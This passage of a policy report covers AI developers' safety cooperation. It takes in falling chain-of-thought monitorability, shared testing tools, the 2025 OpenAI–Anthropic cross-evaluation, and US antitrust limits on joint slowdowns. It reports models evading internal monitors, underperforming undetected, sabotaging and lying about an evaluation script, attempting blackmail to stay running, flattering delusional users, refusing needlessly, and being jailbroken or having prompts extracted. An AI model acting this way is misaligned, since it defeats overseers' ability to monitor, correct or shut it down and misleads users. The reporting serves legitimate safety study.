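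OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 tested the third request. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without getting caught, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. Six months earlier, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had presented models' lack of such control as reassuring.

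OpenAI released Astra anyway, with extra monitoring, arguing that the model was better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But a model may also attract fewer flags because it puts less incriminating material in its reasoning, which weakens this comparison.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, pointed out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written the 2025 paper. OpenAI partly followed the paper's recommendations by measuring the decline and publishing it. Outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI gave the decline enough weight when it decided to release Astra.

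Anthropic has raised concerns similar to OpenAI's about its own most powerful models, and Google DeepMind said that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than the company's earlier models, though its reasoning remained readable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening in the UK AI Security Institute's own tests, some faster than expected. Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers expect chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models grow more intelligent (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026).

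The joint paper probably affected reporting more than research. All three companies now publish results on monitoring reasoning, but OpenAI had published research on it four months before the joint paper and would probably have continued anyway. Shah and Farquhar, who lead safety work at Google DeepMind, see a "tentative industry consensus" that the chain of thought is worth preserving, and give their own team some of the credit. The paper did not stop the decline in monitorability. Davies and Bearman suggest that one reason is that each company may hesitate to make sacrifices for monitorability unless it knows that its competitors will too. Publishing test results lets rivals check on each other, but it doesn't oblige any of them to give up a faster or more capable design.

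### Test tools that rivals have adopted

Shared software is firmer evidence that knowledge has moved between companies, because a developer that builds on a rival's tool usually says so. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses AI agents to test a model in many invented situations, over several turns of conversation, and looks for behaviour such as deception. According to The Decoder, Anthropic built Petri on Inspect, a free testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and first tried it on 14 leading models.

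Google DeepMind then built its own tool, Gram, on Petri. Gram focuses on whether a model is inclined to commit sabotage, uses more realistic situations, and is designed to find the cause of any misbehaviour. Realism matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Google DeepMind could start from Anthropic's work and spend its effort on this harder problem, so the shared work seems to have added to its own research rather than replaced it.

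The UK institute has also used Petri, according to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026). *Donating open source Petri* explains that Anthropic later handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a testing non-profit (unconnected with the Meridian Institute, which ran the AI Safety Fund). Competitors may find it easier to rely on a tool that a rival doesn't control.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both report results on LinuxArena, a set of tests for AI agents working on live software. But Davies and Bearman found no standard set-up for comparing developers' monitors, and sharing a test is less useful if each company runs it differently.

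Models' raw reasoning is harder to share than software. Companies hide it partly to prevent distillation, so a developer may be able to run a rival's tests while outsiders can't check the results. METR got around this in a pilot where companies showed it their internal models' reasoning under agreed terms.

### Whether company money steers the research

Companies that pay for safety research have an interest in what it finds, and the tobacco industry's joint research programme is a well-known example of the danger. Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports OpenAI's statement that its money for the Alignment Project will not affect which projects are chosen. This assurance is fairly convincing, because a government institute oversees the selection and OpenAI supplies only about a fifth of the money.

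The AI Safety Fund is more exposed to this criticism now that the FMF runs it. Some of its grants could still embarrass the companies, since a good virology test may reveal that their models are dangerous. But funders can influence research by choosing its subject, even if they never interfere with the results. The 11 titles from December 2025 concern AI systems and how people use or oversee them. None concerns developers' own conduct, such as whether managers overrule safety staff before a launch. SecureBio and Nemesys Insights have each worked on more than one project for the fund. They may just be good at the work, but a group that hopes for another grant has a reason not to offend the people who award it. An outside selection panel would solve much of this problem at little cost.

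### Whether published safety work speeds up capability

Some safety research could also help companies build stronger models. OpenAI's November study, for example, found that certain design changes make a model better at reasoning without writing anything down. This is a useful warning for safety researchers, but a competitor could make the same changes to improve its next model.

The case for publishing is that large developers would probably discover such effects anyway, and secrecy would leave regulators and smaller research groups unaware of the danger. The objection also barely applies to most of the work described here, because a test of virology knowledge or a tool for catching deception gives a rival almost no information about how to train a better model. Details of model design and training methods could help a rival, so it makes sense to share them only with qualified outsiders.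 Davies and Bearman recommend this for design details and raw reasoning, and note Anthropic's worry that information about its designs could leak.

### How much developers publish

Companies' lists of papers don't show what share of their safety research they publish. Companies rarely discuss their unpublished work, but Shah and Farquhar do so for their team at Google DeepMind. The team published a great deal in the two years to July 2026 and advised on more than 70 pieces of outside work. But Shah and Farquhar say that most of its work on safeguards against severe risks is unpublished, as is its recent experimental work on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can spot mistakes.

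They also say that the team now focuses more on putting its methods into Google's products. If other companies are doing the same, the share of safety research they publish may well fall, because work on a particular product is harder to separate from trade secrets than general research is. The FMF's output of joint guidance has not fallen, with seven briefs and reports in 2024, eight in 2025, and seven in the first seven months of 2026, but guidance is a poor measure of new research. Developers could show whether the share is falling by reporting each year how many safety projects they finished and how many of those they released.

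## Developers testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models, and both published the results on 27 August. This was a stronger check than publishing the tests alone, because a developer that publishes its tests still decides how to run them on its own models.

Newer models have since replaced all six that the two developers tested, so the scores no longer describe current models. The exercise still matters because it appears to be the only time two frontier developers have agreed to test each other's models and published the results.

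### Access and test methods

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models then behind ChatGPT. o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The Claude models can answer with or without this reasoning, and OpenAI usually left it on. The testing took place in June and early July, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan*.

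OpenAI (2025) tested the Claude models through Anthropic's public API, which customers' software uses to send prompts and receive answers. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests, so a dangerous answer in these tests doesn't prove that an ordinary customer could have got the same one. The models could still refuse requests, because developers train that behaviour into the model itself.

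The two companies chose their own tests, which only partly overlapped:

| Subject | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Attempts to extract hidden passwords or override a business's instructions | No comparable main test |
| Misuse | 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways | Long simulated conversations with people seeking dangerous help |
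| Invented facts | Factual questions without web search | No comparable main test |
| Flattery | No comparable main test | Simulated users, some with delusional beliefs |
| Deceptive behaviour | 13 staged tasks, run 100 times each | Staged opportunities for blackmail, leaks and sabotage |

Anthropic relied heavily on automation. An online summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describes AI agents that generated thousands of simulated conversations. Another agent ran 50 open-ended investigations of each model, lasting about 100 turns apiece. Researchers also built some scenarios by hand, including one in which a model could deny someone medical care.

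### Following instructions

Businesses that build on a model give it standing instructions, which it should follow even when a user asks for something different. OpenAI hid a password in instructions of this kind and tried to trick several models into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 got perfect scores. On a harder version, the Claude models did as well as OpenAI's reasoning models or slightly better. The attacks still worked occasionally. Opus 4 once identified a trick but then revealed the password while explaining what it was going to do.

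The Claude models also did slightly better than o3 at resisting users who tried over several turns to make them break their standing instructions. But OpenAI's testers had found the prompts for this test by attacking OpenAI's own models, then replayed them against Claude. The test was therefore good at catching known weaknesses in OpenAI's models but could easily have missed weaknesses in Claude.

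Some of the failures were good behaviour. In one scenario, the model had to speak only in poems, and a user then described a friend's severe allergic reaction. Every model dropped the poetry and gave direct advice, which counted as breaking the rules.

### Misuse, and a disagreement about o4-mini

In OpenAI's main jailbreak test, all the reasoning models resisted most attacks, with the Claude models scoring slightly below o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models were most vulnerable to requests phrased in the past tense. When asked for the best tactics for promoting racism "in the past", both Claude models gave a list, while o3 and o4-mini resisted.

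OpenAI then read many of the apparent failures by hand and concluded that most of Claude's shortfall came from mistakes by the automatic grader. For example, when a landlord asked for a polite way to turn away families and disabled people, the grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused outright, but failed Opus 4, which listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants. Such mistakes affected every model but were more common for Claude. They could also change the score substantially, because it covered only the most harmful tenth of the jailbreak attempts.

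In Anthropic's misuse tests, however, o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks. They often helped when simply asked. Claude Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3, and Claude Opus 4 resisted more than the other three OpenAI models but sometimes helped.

Both results can be right. OpenAI mostly tested whether disguising a forbidden question could get the model to answer it. Anthropic held longer conversations with the model and sometimes gave it standing instructions that encouraged it to be permissive. A model can be good at recognizing disguised questions and still comply too readily when a business appears to have approved the request. OpenAI's jailbreak scores alone would have made o4-mini look safer than it was.

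### Deception and flattery

OpenAI designed its 13 deception tasks with Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for scheming. One task gave an agent an evaluation script to tidy up, along with information that its own funding depended on a low result. OpenAI counted how often the agent sabotaged the script or lied about what it had done. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates, and the two companies' models barely differed overall.

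That tie is hard to interpret. OpenAI and Apollo had developed almost all the tasks against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, so one would expect OpenAI's models to do worse. Claude might have done worse than OpenAI's models on a neutral set of tasks.

OpenAI noticed that o3 usually wrote plainly in its reasoning that it was going to lie, while Opus 4 tended not to, even when it went on to mislead. Opus 4's deception would therefore have been harder to catch by monitoring its reasoning.

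Anthropic found that every model it tested, including its own, would attempt blackmail to stay in operation if the scenario offered a clear opportunity and a strong reason. In a separate sabotage test, the Claude models succeeded more often than OpenAI's, mainly because they were better at complex tasks in general. After allowing for that difference in ability, o4-mini was relatively effective.

All the models also flattered users at times. In the most worrying cases, a model at first challenged a simulated user's paranoid or delusional beliefs, then started to agree with them. This happened most with Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* noted that Anthropic rated o3 better aligned overall than its own models.

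### Refusing to answer or answering wrongly

The companies' models differed most clearly in how they handled uncertainty about facts. OpenAI asked the models for details about real people, such as birth dates and spouses, and gave them a set of short, difficult factual questions. The models couldn't search the web. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, while OpenAI's models usually tried. On the questions about people, OpenAI's o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but it also made up more answers.

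On the short questions, o3 and the two Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers. As a hypothetical example, suppose two models each get 100 questions, and each is right on half of those it answers. A correct answer earns one point, and declining earns nothing.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if an error costs half a point | Score if an error costs two points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
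| Cautious | 15 | 15 | 70 | 7.5 | −15 |
| Willing | 50 | 50 | 0 | 25 | −50 |

The model more willing to answer is better for a pub quiz, where a wrong guess does little harm. The cautious model is better for medical records because it makes fewer errors, though a model that declined every question would make fewer still.

OpenAI took Claude's refusals as a sign that the models were aware of their own uncertainty. Its figures only partly support this. A model that declines the questions it is likely to get wrong should be right more often when it does answer. But Sonnet 4 declined 81 per cent of questions about music and was right on only a quarter of the rest. Opus 4 declined 62 per cent and was right on half of the rest.

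OpenAI wrote that so many refusals limited Claude's usefulness, a judgement that favors the way it designs its own models. But in the same report it treated declining as better than giving a wrong answer, and reported that GPT-4o did best on the questions about people, ahead of o3. It also noted that the models do extremely well on these questions when they can search the web, so the difference mattered less in ordinary use.

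Anthropic found that o3 was the model most likely to refuse. It wrongly refused in about 4 per cent of extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1 per cent for Sonnet 4. Each company therefore found the other's model too cautious, Claude about facts and o3 about unusual requests.

### Why the scores were not a fair contest

Both companies warned against reading the results as a ranking. OpenAI said it knew its own models too well for an even comparison, and had made only minimal changes to adapt its tests to Claude. Anthropic used Claude models to summarise and score much of the output, which could have biased the results. In most of its tests, Anthropic also communicated with OpenAI's models in a way that OpenAI doesn't recommend, which may have disadvantaged the reasoning models.

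OpenAI's maths tutor test shows how much a test's setup can affect the results. The model had to guide a pupil without giving away the answer, while the user tried to talk it into doing so. OpenAI's models accept a separate "developer message", and when OpenAI put the rules there, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. Claude had no equivalent, so OpenAI left the feature out of the main comparison. This made the test more even but lowered GPT-4.1's score.

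The scenarios were artificial, and both o3 and Opus 4 sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, which could have changed how they behaved. Neither company estimated how often the same behaviour would occur in real use. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* quotes Anthropic's researchers as calling the science of such tests "new and far from mature".

The companies also decided for themselves which tests to run and which results to publish. Because customers were already using all six models, no launch depended on what the testers found.

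### What changed afterwards

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August 2025, before the results came out, and said the model flattered users less, invented fewer facts and resisted misuse better. It didn't attribute these improvements to Anthropic's tests, which had ended only about a month before the launch, leaving little time to act on them. OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings broadly matched the problems it was already working on, and that the exercise had led it to re-examine some of its own tests.

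Anthropic's closest thing to a follow-up was Petri, a tool it released that October. Other developers and researchers can use it to run similar automated tests without a special agreement.

Relations between Anthropic and OpenAI did not noticeably improve. Anthropic later withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude in a dispute over its terms of service, which both companies said was unrelated to the joint tests, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

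In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had come close to a new agreement. Citing a podcast's summary of that reporting, Ehsan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies had reached the contract stage before abandoning the talks "for unknown reasons". Neither company appears to have published results from a second round since, and no other developer has publicly joined one.

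Developers still test rivals' released models on their own initiative. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations on more than a dozen models from six developers, including Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Anyone with API access can do much of this, so an agreement matters most when it gives testers something they can't buy, such as relaxed filters, a model's raw reasoning or an unreleased model. Government institutes sometimes get more access. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tested a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 and read its full reasoning (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026).

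### The proposal to test models before release

In July 2026, Elon Musk suggested that leading developers get a week or two to examine each other's new models before launch. The government would step in only if a company ignored a problem that a rival had found. Quiroz-Gutierrez pointed out in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that this would go beyond what the Frontier Model Forum does, since its members don't share unreleased models with each other.

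Musk repeated the idea in September. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026) that he wanted to include China's leading developers and thought the system could start quickly because it needed no new regulator. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called it "the smartest safety idea in months", according to Ehsan.

Early access would fix the largest weakness of the 2025 exercise, because a company could still delay the release or repair the model. But a week or two is a short time for testing. In 2025, the testing alone ran from June into July, and OpenAI had to read many answers by hand to discover that its grader was wrong. Better automation would help, though a rushed tester is more likely to raise false alarms.

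Companies also have good reasons to refuse. The tester would learn about an unreleased product and could use the model's answers for distillation. Ehsan adds that a company would face greater liability if it released a model despite a rival's written warning. Companies can avoid that added liability by not taking part, so he thinks cross-testing will probably last only if every company has to participate.

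### What a competitor brings as a tester

An in-house team tends to build tests around failures it has already seen, and a competitor has seen different ones. In the tutor test, o3 and Sonnet 4 did about equally well, but different tricks worked on them. Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to authority better than o3 but more often accepted claims that the rules had changed. A company that had tested only one of these models might never have thought to test for the other's weakness.

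VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic's view that "no single research team can explore the full space" of useful tests. OpenAI agreed that some of Anthropic's scenarios, such as those on whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour, went beyond its own usual tests. A competitor also has the expertise and computing power to test thoroughly. But OpenAI did not report that Anthropic had found any serious flaw it hadn't known about, so the exercise seems to have mostly confirmed known problems, which is useful but less impressive than finding new ones.

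A company testing a competitor's model can be too harsh, because bad results might win it customers or, under Musk's plan, delay the competitor's launch. It can also be unfair by accident if its tools don't suit the competitor's model.

A developer testing a competitor's model may be too lenient because the competitor will soon test its models in return. Repeated dealings help rivals keep their promises, but can just as easily lead them to be lenient with each other. Both companies also lose if the public comes to distrust AI in general. Ehsan warns that the two leading developers could end up certifying each other, making it harder for smaller companies to compete without making anyone much safer.

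Anthropic and OpenAI showed little sign of judging each other's models harshly in 2025. Anthropic rated OpenAI's o3 above its own models, and OpenAI corrected grading errors that had made Claude look worse. But the models were already on sale, so these concessions carried little risk and are weak evidence of how either company would treat a rival's unreleased model.

An outside body could guard against exaggeration by trying to reproduce a competitor's most serious findings before anyone acted on them. Leniency would be harder to detect, because the outside body would have to look for problems that the competitor had missed or chosen not to report.

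## Where competition law limits safety cooperation

Under Musk's proposal for testing before release, a company that delayed a launch because a rival had found a fault would still be deciding for itself. If the two companies agreed not to launch for three months, they could be breaking US antitrust law, even if both sincerely feared a disaster. Companies have much more freedom to exchange warnings and write tests than to agree on what they will sell and when.

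### What section 1 prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, dates from 1890 and prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, that would cover most business contracts, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has applied it only to unreasonable restraints. Section 1 also covers only agreements, so a company that delays its own model, as Anthropic did in November 2026, is not covered if it decides alone.

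Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors as illegal whatever their effects, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps competition. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then show that it also helps competition, for example by producing something that none of them could have made alone. Even then, the plaintiff can win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits.

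Customers who win an antitrust suit can claim three times their losses. Suppose 20 million people pay $20 a month for a chatbot, and a court finds that an agreement between companies made the service 5 per cent less valuable for six months. The customers would have lost $120 million, so the companies would owe $360 million. A plaintiff can collect the whole sum from any one of the companies.

### Which kinds of cooperation carry the most risk

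| Form of cooperation | Antitrust risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Telling rivals about a vulnerability | Low | Each company can improve its product and still decides for itself what to do |
| Agreeing on a test standard | Low to moderate | Customers can compare models more easily, but companies can write a standard that shuts out a rival |
| Agreeing not to release a model | High | Customers lose a product they could have bought |
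| Agreeing to slow development | Very high | Companies stop competing on the quality of all their future models |

In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. Jailbreak reports are similar to this information, but the risk rises if the sender adds when its next model will launch or how capable it will be, since rivals could use that to plan their own launches. Capabilities of concern are therefore a more sensitive subject than jailbreaks, legally as well as commercially.

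Companies in other industries have used safety standards to shut out competitors. In a case the US Supreme Court decided in 1988, a maker of steel electrical conduit and its allies had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted against approving plastic conduit. The Court upheld the ruling against the company. AI developers could similarly exclude smaller rivals by agreeing on a safety test that only a very large company could afford to run.

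An agreement not to release a model has the best chance in court if it is short and addresses a specific flaw. If two developers find that the same flaw lets strangers take control of their agents, they might be able to defend a two-week delay while both fix it. A promise to develop all models more slowly, with no end date, looks much more like a limit on output.

### Protections that already exist

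The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, passed in 1984 for joint research and extended to joint production in 1993, guarantees that courts will judge such ventures under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, not three times as much. A joint project to build a virology test for AI models could qualify, but an agreement to slow AI development probably could not, because the act generally excludes agreements that restrict the partners' other research.

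The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives standards bodies the same two protections. To qualify, a body must be open, balance the interests of those affected, work by consensus and allow appeals. The law covers the body but not the companies that take part in it, so it would not protect Google, OpenAI and Anthropic even if the authority they are planning qualified.

Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. These letters and opinions help, but customers and state governments can still sue. In December 2024, the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, so companies now have less guidance when they decide whether to ask for a letter or opinion.

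The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further by giving companies an antitrust exemption when they exchange information about cyber threats for security purposes. The exemption clearly covers information about the theft of a model's weights through a hacked server. It less clearly covers information about a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain how to grow a pathogen, because nobody has broken into a computer. Congress let the act lapse at the end of September 2025, revived it that November, and later renewed it only until 30 September 2026. Companies can rely on it for exchanges after that date only if Congress has renewed it again.

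Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is a less familiar route. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Attorney General must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. Section 708 would suit a coordinated delay better than the other routes, but only if the administration wanted the delay.

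Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. That seems right for research, standards and warnings, but existing law gives companies much less room to slow down together without government sponsorship.

### How carmakers cooperated to do less

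Carmakers have twice faced competition cases over joint work on pollution control, once in the United States and once in the EU. In both cases, the authorities accused them of agreeing to limit their efforts.

In January 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. Since the 1950s, the companies had run a joint research programme on exhaust pollution and shared the resulting patents without charging each other. The department alleged that they had also agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls and not to install certain devices before agreed dates.

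The companies had an obvious motive, since drivers would not pay much extra for a cleaner exhaust when most of the benefit went to other people. A company that proved a device worked also gave regulators a reason to require it on every car. Because each company received its rivals' discoveries for free, none gained much by discovering something first. The spillover models discussed earlier assume companies that choose their research jointly will do more of it when spillovers are high. The carmakers' case suggests that they may choose to do less when the main result of success is a new legal duty.

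The automakers settled in October 1969 without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement barred them from restraining each other's work on pollution control and required them to license the shared patents to others for free.

The European Commission's 2021 case concerned AdBlue, a liquid that diesel cars inject into their exhaust to break down harmful nitrogen oxides. A larger tank lets a car use more of the liquid between refills, so it can clean its exhaust more thoroughly. The Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had agreed on tank sizes and refill ranges between 2009 and 2014, and had assured each other that none would clean beyond the legal minimum. It fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total, while Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

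The cars met the legal standard, but the companies had given up competing to exceed it. The Commission objected to this, but told them that it had no concerns about a common design for the tank's filler neck, shared quality standards for the liquid, or joint work on dosing software.

The same distinction is useful for AI. Suppose developers agree that every model should resist at least 95 per cent of a set of jailbreaks before release. Each can still try to reach 99 per cent and advertise the result. If they also agree that none will exceed 95 per cent, or that none will publish its score, their agreement resembles the carmakers'. Antitrust law then protects the public by keeping companies competing on safety.

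### Why good intentions are a weak defence

Unlike the carmakers' agreements, a slowdown is meant to make the product safer. That purpose may not help under the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*.

The society's code of ethics prohibited engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners, and that badly designed buildings and bridges could kill people. The Court did not dispute that bad engineering was dangerous, but it held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Under the rule of reason, companies can therefore defend an agreement only by arguing that it benefits competition, not by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

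The argument for a slowdown has the same structure as the engineers' argument, since its supporters believe that competition leads developers to take too little care. A court that followed the 1978 decision could agree with them and still reject the argument as a defence, because the decision leaves exceptions to Congress.

Safety can still matter under the decision. If customers want safe models but can't judge safety themselves, a common test helps them choose, which benefits competition. Companies could defend a short joint delay for repairs on similar grounds, since customers would get a better product. This argument is weaker for catastrophic risks, because a chatbot subscriber may gain little from a delay that mainly protects other people from a biological attack.

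Lawyers disagree about how far the 1978 decision goes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected views from antitrust experts in November. One wrote that the decision "arguably" prevents courts from weighing safety against lost competition, and warned that companies would soon offer other social goals as excuses. Others were confident that the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. These experts may disagree less than it seems, because they could all be right about a shared safety test and still disagree about an agreement to slow development.

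### The Schiff and Banks bill

On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill to create an exemption. Two representatives introduced it in the House with seven cosponsors from both parties. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Schiff's office, presents it mainly as a defence against distillation by foreign companies, but the bill's text covers much more.

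**Covered risks.** The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* lists six kinds of risk:

- theft, distillation or use of AI by China or another designated adversary, if it seriously threatens national security;
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure, such as power or water supplies;
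- AI that makes it substantially harder for people to oversee it or shut it down;
- AI that improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these;
- weak protection against unauthorised access, if it could lead to one of the other dangers or benefits an adversary.

These fit the FMF's work closely but leave out most everyday harms, so companies that wanted to agree on limits for children's chatbots would have to rely on existing law.

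**Exchange of information.** The bill would let two or more companies share information about a covered risk, or help each other with staff, data or software, if they acted in good faith and only for security. The recipient would have to use what it learned for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. The FMF's members already accept similar limits under their own agreement, but the bill would make those limits a condition of legal protection.

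The bill would also let companies agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI to reduce a covered risk. They would first have to notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing, naming the risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need approval, and the bill sets no waiting period or maximum length for a delay.

The notice would stay secret. The government could use it only to decide whether to seek an injunction, and could not release it under freedom of information law. Secrecy makes sense for an unrepaired flaw, but it could also keep customers and smaller competitors from learning that the largest developers had agreed to hold back a product.

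**Burden of proof.** A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and solely for security, though an insubstantial part of the action could have another purpose. This could still be hard to prove because a pause also saves a developer money and relieves it of having to match its rivals. A plaintiff would search the company's emails for signs that an executive welcomed the savings. The company might therefore win under the exemption, but only after a long lawsuit.

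**Exclusions.** The bill's clause on exchanging information does not permit price-fixing, dividing markets, monopolising, boycotts, or exchanging information on prices and costs. These exclusions don't apply to the clause on coordinated delay, although *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, describes them as strict guardrails. The delay clause still wouldn't permit price-fixing, because price-fixing isn't a way of delaying AI for safety. Whether it would permit a boycott is less certain, because developers might agree to withhold a dangerous model from a whole class of customers and call it a limit on deployment.

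**Injunctions.** The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if he showed that the agreement was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. For example, he might argue that a pause by US developers would let a less careful foreign company take the lead. Private plaintiffs could still sue over anything outside the exemption.

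The sponsors had already reduced the government's control over such agreements. An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), required companies to notify both the FTC and the Attorney General. Either could remove the exemption by determining that the companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. The July bill gives the FTC no role and leaves that determination to a court. This makes the exemption more dependable for companies but weakens a check that critics would want.

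Google is the only frontier developer on the published list of endorsers. The bill went to committee. According to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill at one point. Congress had enacted nothing by mid-September, however, and the Chamber's experts were still debating in November whether it should.

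### Amodei's essay and the reply from Washington

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry in an essay to slow down together and put more effort into safety. He wrote that the government should mediate talks between developers or at least make them possible, which would require it to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, publicly supported him the same day. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had argued the opposite two days earlier, as Parekh (2026) noted in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*.

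The request was ambiguous about what a waiver would cover. Discussing how to test models carries little legal risk, but discussing pace could lead to an agreement on it. An agency also can't promise that customers won't sue, so a waiver would probably need an act of Congress to do what Amodei wanted.

Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work. He also welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Altman's position is sound if that work consisted of tests and warnings, but he was taking a considerable legal risk if it also covered how fast to train new models.

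Officials and senators reacted coldly. On 15 September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He thought they wanted barriers against new competitors, though he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) reported that President Trump also resisted a slowdown and attacked Anthropic. By October, AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. By "moat-digging", the administration meant that the companies were protecting their own position.

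### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this lowers the value of a subscription. They want triple damages, a court order against the alleged agreement, and a jury trial.

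*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint based on public statements, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, and describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal danger, and Altman's reply as evidence that they went ahead anyway. The plaintiffs don't claim that the companies invented their safety fears, and may not need to under the 1978 decision.

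The case has obvious weaknesses. To survive an early motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible. Executives who say the industry should slow down have not necessarily promised each other anything, particularly if nobody has said by how much or for how long. Lehane's remark helps the plaintiffs more than the essay does because it describes actual joint work, though that work may have been safety research. The plaintiffs must also show that they lost something, and it is hard to put a dollar value on improvements a chatbot might have had.

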